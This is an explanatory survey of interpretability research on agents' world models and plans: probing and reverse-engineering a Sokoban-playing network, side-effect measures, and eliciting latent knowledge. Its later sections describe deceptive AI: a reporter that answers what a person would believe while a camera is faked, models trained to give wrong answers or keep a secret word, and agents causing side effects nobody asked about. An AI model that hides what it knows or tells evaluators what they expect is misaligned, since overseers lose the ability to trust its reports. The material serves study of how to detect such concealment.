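*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such changes last in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, three predictors that generate images of what will happen next. The tests used a survival game, the platform game CoinRun, and CartPole. Each predictor first ran for four steps without interference. The researchers then changed its activations during one prediction and let it continue for eight more. They compared the results with an unedited run with the same actions and random noise, and scored both against the real images.

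To see how much an ideal edit could achieve, they replaced the predictor's activations with those it would have computed from the real observation. In one CoinRun example, this raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in the unedited run. The ideal edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations of predictor and game, but its benefit shrank over time in five.

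An ideal edit requires the real observation, which nobody has for an imagined vase. The researchers therefore tried ten methods that learn from past examples which change to make. The best method did worse than the ideal edit over the following steps in eight of the nine combinations of predictor and game, and many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Some edits were too weak, and others pointed in the wrong direction. In 25 of the 90 combinations of method, predictor and game, the edits improved predictions on the examples used to tune the methods but worsened them on new ones.

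Yao and colleagues also found where the effects of an edit persisted by resetting one part of a predictor at the next step and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. In DIAMOND, which has no separate memory and works from the last four images, the effects persisted mainly in the newest image. In DreamerV3 they persisted in the recurrent memory, and in STORM they persisted in both the latest code and the stored history. An edit to a part that the predictor soon discards can look successful at first but have little effect later.

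Most of the methods are trained to improve only the prediction they edit. One of them was retrained to improve the next four predictions instead. For DIAMOND on CartPole, this increased its average benefit over eight steps from 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The retrained version did better than the original by that measure in five of the nine combinations, and did better over steps 17 to 24 of a longer test in six. But for DIAMOND on CoinRun, it made the edited image 8.7 points less accurate and left the next eight predictions slightly worse than with no edit.

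## What reverse-engineering a small planning agent revealed

Unlike DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, the Sokoban agents have no built-in predictor, so they could learn the game's dynamics only by training for reward. Researchers studied these agents first with probes and interventions and later by reading the weights, so we can check what the simpler methods missed.

### The plan that probes found

Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times and updates the memory on each pass.

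The probes predicted the next push off a square far better from the network's activations than from the board. Also giving a probe the activations of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and often several grew at once. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, the arrows became steadily better predictions of its later moves. These examples suggested that the network searched from both ends, but the probes could not show how it produced the arrows.

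To test whether the agent uses this plan, Bush and colleagues added probe vectors to its memory. In 200 levels they tried to make the agent walk the long way round, and in another 200 they tried to make it push a box the long way round. The table shows the percentage of levels in which this worked, and the percentage in which random vectors of about the same size had the same effect.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
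|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes similar tests on harder levels, with a DRC trained for 2 billion steps. A probe predicted the direction of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Edits based on this probe redirected a box as intended 49% of the time. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Edits that would have left a box stuck tended to fail.

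The researchers found no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared them, and could not use a probe to find a value for each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search through alternatives.

### Channels that store future moves

Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the weights of the same network. They organised its memory into channels. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so it forms a grid with the same layout as the board. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and the researchers inspected all of them by hand.

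Many channels store future moves directly. A strong value at some square in a "box right" channel, for example, means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Twenty channels store box moves in a single direction, ten store the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. Of the rest, eight mainly mark targets, eight hold the agent's next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

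Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the second push appears in a short-term channel.

### Kernels that extend a plan

The network updates its channels with kernels, which are small grids of weights. A typical kernel computes a square's new value in one channel from the old values of that square and its eight neighbours in the same or another channel. The network applies the same kernel at every square.

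Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. The box has to move right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The kernels that process the picture of the board start the plan at both ends by putting, say, 1 in the "box right" channel at squares 2 and 5. A forward extension kernel then adds 0.8 times each square's value to the square on its right, so square 3 gets 0.8. A backward kernel does the same towards the left, so square 4 gets 0.8. After one update the channel contains the whole route. The kernels also add 0.8 to square 1, behind the box, and to square 6, the target, but other weights contribute negative values there, which stop the route from growing too far.

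These kernels encode part of the game's dynamics. The forward kernel for "box right" shifts values one square to the right because that is where a push to the right moves a box, and the kernels for the other directions shift values in their own directions. Turn kernels connect different directions. A push to the right from square 3 puts the box on square 4, so a turn kernel can copy the value at square 3 of "box right" to square 4 of "box down". Turn kernels have smaller weights than forward kernels, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

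Another kernel converts box moves into agent moves. The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so this kernel copies "box down" values into an "agent down" channel one square higher. Taufeeque and colleagues describe all this as part of a transition model, but they did not find a component that takes a whole board and a move and returns the next board, as a simulator would.

### One small level, step by step

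In one test level, a single box is above and to the left of its target. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally good.

1. During the first step, the network starts both routes. The "box down" and "box right" channels have similar values at the box's square, and other values appear next to the target.
2. Over the next few passes, the straight kernels extend both routes from both ends, and the turn kernels take them round the corners. Negative values stop them at the target and at obstacles.
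3. At the box's square, the two directions compete. Kernels between the short-term channels subtract each direction's value from the others, while each direction also reinforces itself. The reinforcement is slightly stronger for "down" than for "right", which breaks the tie. By the end of the second step, "down" has won.
4. The extension kernels strengthen the rest of the winning route, and the right-then-down route fades.
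5. The network converts the box's route into moves for the agent. One group of channels picks out the move planned for the agent's current square, and another spreads that move across the whole board. The final layers read it from there and output the action.

The researchers call the third stage a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes remained active, which confirms that these kernels select the route.

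### Backing out of a dead end

A larger level, 20 squares by 20, shows how the network abandons a route. The route growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could continue upwards or turn. The kernels that extend a route straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn it, so the route continued upwards until it met a wall, turned there, and ran into a second wall.

The network puts strongly negative values on wall squares, and the extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones. In the corridor example, a value of −1 at a wall would add −0.8 to the square next to it. In the larger level, negative values spread back along the failed route and weakened the upward branch at the junction. The other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box.

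When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the second wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall instead of backing out. They repeated the test across 512 levels, on planned moves that lost more than half their value in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85% of cases in long-term channels, but only 49% in short-term ones. Short-term channels also turn negative when one direction suppresses another, so some of the short-term cases were probably unrelated to dead ends.

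### How much the account explains

To test whether the path channels matter for long plans, the researchers erased what they had carried over from the previous step. The network then solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number of levels solved by only 10.5%. The number of channels erased does not fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still led to a 41.3% reduction.

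Editing the channels also changed the agent's moves as the labels predicted, about 99% of the time for the next-move channels. For box moves, edits to the channels scored 86.3% and edits using the earlier probe scored 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. For agent moves, the scores were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

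The account also helped repair a failure. The network could solve zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones because the values in its path channels faded over long distances. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve levels of up to 25 by 25, with no further training.

Four other networks, trained from different random weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. An automatic labelling method found an average of about 27 box channels and 7 agent channels per network across all five. Most of the networks also had a clear winner-takes-all pattern.

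These tests provide strong evidence that the mechanisms exist, but they don't measure how many of the agent's moves someone could predict from the account. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and returns to the first, and the account doesn't explain when the agent will switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

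The labels are only approximate as well. A simple formula based on the current board and the agent's later moves predicted the values in the box channels with an average correlation of 0.66. The true match may be better, because the formula cannot account for routes that the network evaluated and dropped. The kernels are also less tidy than in the corridor example. Their averages clearly show the extension pattern, but most of the individual "box down" kernels that the researchers display depart from it, often by a shift or an extra square or two.

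### What the probes had missed

Probes had already recovered where the agent will push each box, which is the most useful part of its knowledge for predicting its behaviour. They had also provided good evidence that this plan controls the agent's moves, and Bush and colleagues had correctly inferred from the arrows that the plan grows from both ends.

The tentative conclusion that the network doesn't search now looks wrong, or at least too strong. Its weights show that it develops competing routes, weakens those that fail and selects the strongest, which nearly meets the earlier paper's definition of search. The probe for plan values may have failed because the network doesn't store a separate value for each plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the strength of the path channels serves this purpose, and in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they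 call it "sort of a value function".

This substitute for value differs from the training reward. That reward deducts 0.1 for each step, and the agent normally takes short routes, so an observer would conclude that it prefers them. To test this, the researchers loaded two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both needed two more squares, the network chose the longer route because its straight final stretch reached the target with a higher value. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route.

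The network therefore favours the route that connects first and most strongly. This is usually the shortest route, because each update extends a route by only one square. Neither behaviour on ordinary levels nor a probe of the finished plan alone could have distinguished this preference from a preference for the shortest route.

Feature dictionaries added less. A sparse autoencoder helped the researchers notice that the network represents its next action, but they then found the same information in single channels. The best dictionary feature for "left" had an F1 score of 76%, compared with 85% for both the best channel and a linear probe.

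### What made the network readable, and what it cost

The network was easier to interpret mainly because its memory has the same layout as the board. Researchers could display a channel as a picture and see a route, after correcting for channels that were a square or two out of place. Most kernels connect only neighbouring squares, so researchers could read a kernel as movement in a particular direction. The same algorithm would be much harder to recognise in a network whose memory is an unordered list of numbers.

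This design limits how disorderly the knowledge can become, though nobody chose it to make the agent readable. The network applies the same kernels across the whole board, so it can't easily learn unrelated rules for pushing boxes in different corners. It did learn a separate rule for each direction, with three channels for pushing boxes up and six for pushing them down, each with its own kernels. This mildly supports the view that training stores one concept in several pieces. But some of the duplication is useful, because values can travel further in a single step when they pass through several layers.

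The network is also tiny, with 1.29 million parameters, about 0.8 million of them in the final layers that turn the plan into an action. The largest language model in the study of neuron-level modules has more than 90,000 times as many. Even so, the work took years. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* says the work began with a smaller maze-solving network in February 2023, and Taufeeque and colleagues first released their account of the Sokoban weights in June 2025.

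AI systems may reduce the work this takes. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them to find out whether such networks form plans. The teams had no access to the web or to the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung divided those findings into 11 parts, and the teams recovered 8.3 of them on average. They did best at probing and worse at interventions, and they missed that plans grow from both ends.

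The result may overstate the AI agents' ability, because their underlying models came out about a year after the original paper, which may have been in their training data. The task also covered only the earlier probing work, so the result doesn't show whether AI agents could have worked out the kernels.

### Agents in a more open-ended world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents in a world much less like a puzzle. In ForageWorld, an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares. It sees only the nearest 9 by 11 squares, and each arena is new to it. The agents are model-free, with a recurrent memory of 512 numbers that has no map-like layout.

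The agents first explored in widening loops and then returned directly to places where they had found food. The researchers compared the places agents chose to return to with the others they had visited. Agents preferred places where they had seen more food and met fewer predators, which they could only have known from memory. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse.

The researchers also trained linear decoders on the memory. These predicted an agent's position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, better than a baseline based on the average distance travelled. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as planning without an explicit world model. The evidence is weaker than in the Sokoban results, because an agent far from its starting point often heads back, so its current position alone would help to predict its future one. It also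 comes from decoding and behaviour, not from edits to the memory that make an agent change course.

The clearest evidence of readable knowledge in ForageWorld comes from agents that received extra training to predict their own position. The decoders worked only on these agents. Without the extra training, decoding fell to chance, and the agents also did worse in large arenas. Simmons-Edler and colleagues infer that the agents without it failed to represent their position, but a linear decoder would also fail if those agents stored their position in another form, as happened with the first linear probes of Othello-GPT.

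## Whether the side effects of a plan can be read from the agent's model

Researchers have read current states and plans from the networks of small agents. If they could map an agent's whole world model, they might also run it forward under a plan and look for side effects. For example, a delivery robot's model might predict that the robot will knock over a vase on its planned route, and someone could change the route before the robot set off.

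This can work only if four conditions hold:

1. The agent stores the variable that the side effect changes, such as the position of the vase.
2. The agent computes what this particular plan will do to that variable.
3. People can decode the result from the agent's network or its behaviour.
4. Someone knows to ask about it.

If any of these fails, the reader finds no broken vase, which looks exactly like a safe plan.

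In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor because it mistook her hair for dust. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) use this case in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* to argue that side effects often come from gaps in an agent's model. If the robot had no way to represent hair, nobody could have predicted the accident from its model. An agent can also represent a side effect but not that it is bad. For example, a robot may register that it has scratched a wall but have no information that people mind scratches. This is less of a problem when a person inspects the model, because they can judge the side effect themselves.

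An agent may also store a variable without keeping it up to date. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B on texts that describe objects in numbered boxes and changes to the boxes' contents. The probes found no consistent record of the contents of all the boxes in the activations at the end of the text. The model might still work out what is in one box when a question requires it, much like the "lazy" world models that Ruthenis describes.

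To predict a plan's side effects in this way, a researcher would have to run the agent's world model on the plan, which is not always possible. For example, nobody has found a full simulator in the Sokoban network. A researcher could extract the plan from such a network and simulate it elsewhere, but the forecast would then come from the external simulator rather than from what the agent had learned.

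### A box in a corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test for side effects, based on Sokoban. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point per step. A box blocks its way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On the longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up. A separate performance score, which the agent never sees, deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one stuck along a wall.

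If the short route takes five steps and the long one seven, the agent earns 45 points for the short route and 43 for the long one. On the hidden score, the short route gets 35 and the long one still gets 43. An agent trained on the visible reward will therefore take the short route and push the box into a corner.

The rest of this example is a thought experiment about two agents that have both learned to earn as much reward as possible. The penalised agent's reward includes the 10-point deduction. The unpenalised agent trains on the original reward, so it loses no points when a box gets stuck.

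Both agents receive the box's position as input and need it, because the box can block their way. Whether the box is stuck is a separate fact, which the penalised agent has a reason to represent if it trains on many different levels. On a single level, it could simply memorise the seven moves of the long route. The unpenalised agent has no reason to represent whether the box is stuck, because its best moves after the push are the same either way. A minimal summary of its experience would leave this fact out, just as the self-driving car's would leave out the aircraft overhead.

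The penalised agent takes the long route, so its final plan has no stuck box in it. If it predicts a stuck box, the prediction is for a route it then rejects, and the evidence may fade as failed routes do in the Sokoban network. The agent might also avoid the corner out of habit or because of a low value, and a researcher couldn't tell from either one why it does so. The unpenalised agent takes the short route, so it has to predict that the box will move out of its way, but not what happens to the box afterwards.

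A linear probe for whether a box is stuck might work on the penalised agent but would probably fail on the unpenalised one. The reader may not need such a probe, though. If the plan shows that the box will end up in the corner, anyone who knows the rules of Sokoban can see that it will be stuck. The reader finds a side effect that the agent doesn't represent by adding a fact the agent lacks. This method wouldn't help with a consequence that only the agent understood.

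The reader could also use the agent's own dynamics model to check whether any sequence of moves brings the box back. This requires accurate predictions for pushes the agent seldom makes. Once the unpenalised agent has settled on the short route, it gets little further experience of pushing the box from other sides. Querying the agent through its choices has a similar weakness, because queries of limited depth can return a probability of zero for a rare outcome.

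The designers of the penalised agent had already thought of stuck boxes when they wrote the penalty. With the unpenalised agent, someone has to think to ask about the box. That is easy in a level with one movable object, but a real building contains thousands of objects, and each can change in many ways.

The penalised agent is easier to read in nearly every respect, but its designers had already found this side effect and trained the agent to avoid it. Most agents would fall between the two. For example, an agent that had other tasks in the same room, some of which required moving the box, would benefit from learning where the box can and cannot go.

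### Measuring side effects without naming them

Researchers have mostly tried to prevent side effects during training by adding a general penalty to the reward. These penalties are relevant to interpretability because they can detect damage, such as a broken vase, that nobody specified in advance. An interpretability researcher could in principle calculate the same penalties inside an agent's world model.

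One approach is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This takes two forecasts, one with the agent's actions and one without, and a way to measure the distance between the results. Leike and colleagues note that the answer is likely to depend on which variables the state includes and how the measure weighs them. An agent penalised for this distance may avoid its task, or finish it and then undo the benefits, because both bring the world closer to what inaction would have produced.

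*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses this comparison to score agents in a world that changes on its own. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each grid cell lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in a blue area and 1 for each red cell it removes. Green patterns earn nothing, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them.

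At the end of a level, Wainwright and Eckersley let the game continue for 1,000 more states and record the average distribution of green cells. They do the same for a copy of the level in which the agent never acted, then calculate how far cells would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a cell by d squares counts as tanh(d/5), which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. A cell that has disappeared counts as 1.

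This calculation is possible in a simulator, though it takes a lot of computation. In a learned world model, it would require forecasts that stay accurate for a very long time, but some successful agents have predictors that can forecast almost nothing 30 steps ahead.

A version that needs less computation compares each action only with doing nothing for the next moment. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a car using this measure might let go of the steering wheel as the least disruptive choice. The measure can also miss delayed damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop, when the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so the agent gets no penalty for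 leaving the door open. Forecasting the effects of each action would add a penalty for opening the door, but the agent has to open it anyway and would still have no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.

Another approach is to check whether the agent could still return to its starting state. This doesn't require a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing, but it does require knowing which states are reachable from which others, including by actions the agent would never choose. It also doesn't distinguish small damage from large. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire both make the starting state unreachable, so they get the same score. Wainwright and Eckersley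 add that measures of this kind are hard to use in random worlds, where almost every state occurs only once.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Their measure therefore considers every state as a possible future goal. If reaching goal i from the current state s takes Nᵢ(s) steps, the agent's extra reward is proportional to the average over all goals of

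γ<sup>Nᵢ(s)</sup>,

where γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and one possible goal is to have the box back on its original square. If the agent took the long route and can push the box back in three steps, this goal contributes 0.9³ = 0.73. If the agent took the short route, the goal is impossible and contributes 0. The agent loses something for every goal that the stuck box rules out, so a kitchen fire would cost it far more than an egg.

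By itself, this reward can make an agent interfere with other people. If someone is eating sushi, all future goals that involve the sushi are about to become impossible, so the agent gains by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. If it would need N′ᵢ steps to reach the goal, the contribution becomes

γ<sup>max(Nᵢ, N′ᵢ)</sup>

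in a world without randomness. The second agent can't recover sushi that someone has eaten, so N′ᵢ is infinite and the goal contributes nothing whatever the real agent does. The box goal still counts, because doing nothing leaves the box free to move. In the small gridworlds they tested, this version avoided both side effects and interference.

The future-task measure, applied to an agent's world model, could detect the stuck box even for the unpenalised agent, provided the model includes the box's position and the rules for pushing it. Nobody would have to name the box. But no measure applied to the model can detect a change in a variable that the model leaves out. If a delivery robot's model doesn't include vases, breaking a vase rules out none of the goals that can be expressed in the model.

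Computing the measure also requires knowing how to reach a huge number of goals, most of which the agent has never pursued. The result is a single number, so a person would still have to look through the goals the plan rules out and decide whether any of them matter.

### Why a list of questions would not be enough

A simpler approach is to list possible side effects and check for each one. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that there are usually more side effects than anyone can list. They say they could easily have taught their agents to leave green patterns alone by penalising damage to them, but this would have shown only that the agents could avoid a side effect someone had named. The agents they trained on the ordinary reward did well at their tasks but tended to cause large side effects.

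Some levels contain both oscillating patterns, which don't recover from a disturbance, and random patterns, which grow back. The agent's immediate effect on both looks much the same, so asking what the agent will touch would not distinguish lasting damage from temporary damage.

The vacuum cleaner accident illustrates the same difficulty outside a simulation. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the problem with hair was discovered only after the product went on sale in Asia. The designers could have asked thousands of questions about furniture, pets and stairs without asking about people who sleep on the floor.

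Someone who can't list every side effect might instead ask one broad question, such as "Will this plan do anything I would object to?" Answering it would require translating the agent's knowledge into human terms, and the person would need a reason to trust the answer.

### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about things people can't observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond by controlling a vault full of machinery. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

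Some of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a burglar replace the diamond with a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must represent internally that the camera would stop showing the real room. People could add more cameras, but a powerful enough search might find a way to make their footage misleading too.

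Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on cases they fully understand and hope it also answers honestly in cases they don't. This seems plausible at first, since the predictor's calculations already represent what is happening, and the reporter would only have to translate them into answers.

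A different reporter would do equally well in training. It works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage and gives that as the answer. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the human simulator and the honest one the direct translator. The table gives both reporters' answers to the question about the diamond.

| What really happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
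|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar carries the diamond out in full view | No | No |
| A burglar takes the diamond in full view, then clumsily covers the camera | No | No |
| A burglar takes the diamond and the camera shows a perfect fake image | No | Yes |

People can label the first three rows correctly, so training can use them, but both reporters get all three right. Their answers differ only on the last row, which nobody could label correctly from the footage. Adding that row to the training data would favour the human simulator, because people would label it "yes".

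The translator's task can also be difficult. In one of the report's examples, a person thinks of the diamond as being inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The translator has to search all these points for the diamond and work out which human description fits. The human simulator only has to interpret the predicted footage, not the predictor's variables.

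The same ambiguity affects questions about side effects. If a person could not foresee that a plan would damage the building's foundations, a human simulator would answer that the foundations were fine, even if the agent's model predicted the damage.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited solutions from the public, says the centre could describe a case where each strategy it had thought of would fail, though such cases may never come up in practice. A follow-up, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to. As its title suggests, the approach looks for something unusual in how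 a prediction is produced, so it might raise an alarm without anyone asking about a specific kind of tampering.

### A formal version of the problem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) expresses the problem in causal influence diagrams. These are networks of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The variables represent features of the world, the agent's decisions, and the rewards it receives in training. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

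The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather. It receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and people ask it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine, labelled Y, influences these measurements, but neither the system nor its developers observe it directly. Y is therefore latent, and the reward can't depend on it directly.

An answer is truthful if it gives the real value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely. Let o be everything the agent observes, and let P<sub>A</sub> be the probabilities in its own model of the world. Then the answer y is honest if

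P<sub>A</sub>(Y = y | o) ≥ P<sub>A</sub>(Y = ŷ | o)

for every other possible value ŷ. An honest agent can be wrong, and a dishonest one can be right by accident. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two standards coincide under suitable conditions. If the observations contain enough information to determine Y, any agent above some level of capability will be truthful whenever it is honest. This seems to suggest that developers can make a capable agent honest by rewarding true answers.

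Two further theorems show why this may fail. Both concern robustly capable agents, which act optimally however conditions in the environment shift, and both assume an evaluator who rewards the agent when its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess.

The first theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes an agent can learn to predict. Suppose the evaluator judges whether it is sunny by temperature alone, so it is wrong on hot, cloudy days, which make up a tenth of the training data. An agent that always gives the true answer earns the reward 90% of the time, while one that predicts the evaluator's guess earns it every time. A robustly capable agent earns the most reward possible, so it must predict the evaluator's guess. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a broader term than "human simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person.

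The second theorem covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong under some other conditions. Honest agents and evaluation simulators then give the same answers throughout training, so both are optimal. A training strategy that accepts any robustly capable agent may produce either one, so it cannot guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback.

This is essentially the vault argument, stated precisely enough to prove. The claim is that training *may* produce a simulator, with no probability given, so gradient descent might favour honest agents in practice. It also doesn't rule out strategies that have some other way to choose between two agents with the same behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback in training. Those methods would need to tell an honest agent from a simulator, which is a demanding test of decoding.

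They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, which makes the problem easier than it would be for a real agent. They ask what an honest answer would mean if a question concerned something with no counterpart in the agent's model, such as ownership in the case of the warehouse robot.

### Facts that stay accurate when the answers don't

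Some experiments have tested whether a network can represent a fact correctly while its answers are wrong. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) gave a language model with 13 billion parameters short texts about two people. Each text stated six facts, covering where each person lives, what they do for work and what they like to eat.

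The method of Feng and colleagues uses one set of linear probes to find names, countries, jobs and foods in the activations, then works out which belong together. If Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, the probes find two names and two countries, but not who lives where. The researchers found a subspace of 50 dimensions, out of 5,120, in which the activations for "Alice" resemble those for "Laos" more than those for "Peru". Matching each country, job and food to the most similar name in this subspace gives complete facts. When they used a random subspace instead, the method never got all six facts right.

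They developed the method on texts written from simple templates, then tested it on short stories and Spanish translations. They also put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before some texts, and trained a version of the model to give wrong answers about the Spanish texts, as an attacker with access to its weights might. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. Overlap is the number of correct facts recovered, divided by the number of different facts in the true and recovered lists combined. For instance, recovering five of six true facts and one wrong one gives 5/7, or 0.71.

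| Text | All six facts right: asking | All six facts right: probes | Overlap: asking | Overlap: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Templates, "answer the opposite" | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories, "answer the opposite" | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish, "answer the opposite" | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
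| Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction made the model's answers much worse but left the probes almost unaffected. Training the model to answer wrongly did more damage, though the probes still recovered many of the facts. In another test, the model's answers tended to treat people in certain jobs as men or women even when this contradicted the text. The probes also showed this bias, though less of it, so a model's internal record can be wrong too.

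The researchers knew every answer beforehand because they had generated the facts from lists of 14 to 60 items, and the probes could return only items on those lists. The text also stated every fact, so the model didn't have to predict the consequences of anything. A model that follows an instruction to answer the opposite is not hiding what it has read. The version trained to answer wrongly is a better test of concealment, and the probes did worst on it.

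### Recovering a hidden word

A model can also store information that its input does not contain. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game based on Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", but never outputs it. The training conversations contained hints but not the word, so each version had to infer it.

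Two interpretability methods were tried on activations from layer 32. The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the network's final step, which turns them into probabilities for the next word. A word can have a high probability at that layer even if the model never says it. The other method used a feature dictionary with about 16,000 directions and picked the ones that were most active while the model gave its hints.

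For comparison, the researchers tried methods that don't look inside the network. They asked the model for the word directly, used prompts designed to trick it, and made it continue from a phrase such as "My secret word is". They also gave the hints to a different language model and had it guess. Each method had ten attempts per secret word, and the table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded.

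| Method | Words recovered |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Continuing a phrase, before the game | 15% |
| Continuing a phrase, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| Feature dictionary, one guess per attempt | 35% |
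| Feature dictionary, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

The interpretability methods recovered words that the model would not reveal when asked, but another model did much better with the hints alone. Cywiński and colleagues argue that this wouldn't work on a model hiding a goal, which might give no hints. That is reasonable, but it means the best result here depends on the game including hints. The 75% for the logit lens also allows up to 50 guesses per word.

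Again, the researchers knew the answers beforehand. They also knew that the secret was a single common noun, and they chose layer 32 because secret words often showed up there. Someone searching for an unknown side effect would not know what kind of thing to look for or which layer to search.

### Asking one model about another's activations

A newer method lets people put questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. They call such a copy an activation oracle. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and the researchers add the activations they want to understand at the placeholders. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the one under study, the new activation is

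h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This gives the added part the same length as h, wherever v comes from.

The oracle trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model received or the mood of a text, and others are about which words came just before or after the activations. None of the training activations come from models with planted secrets.

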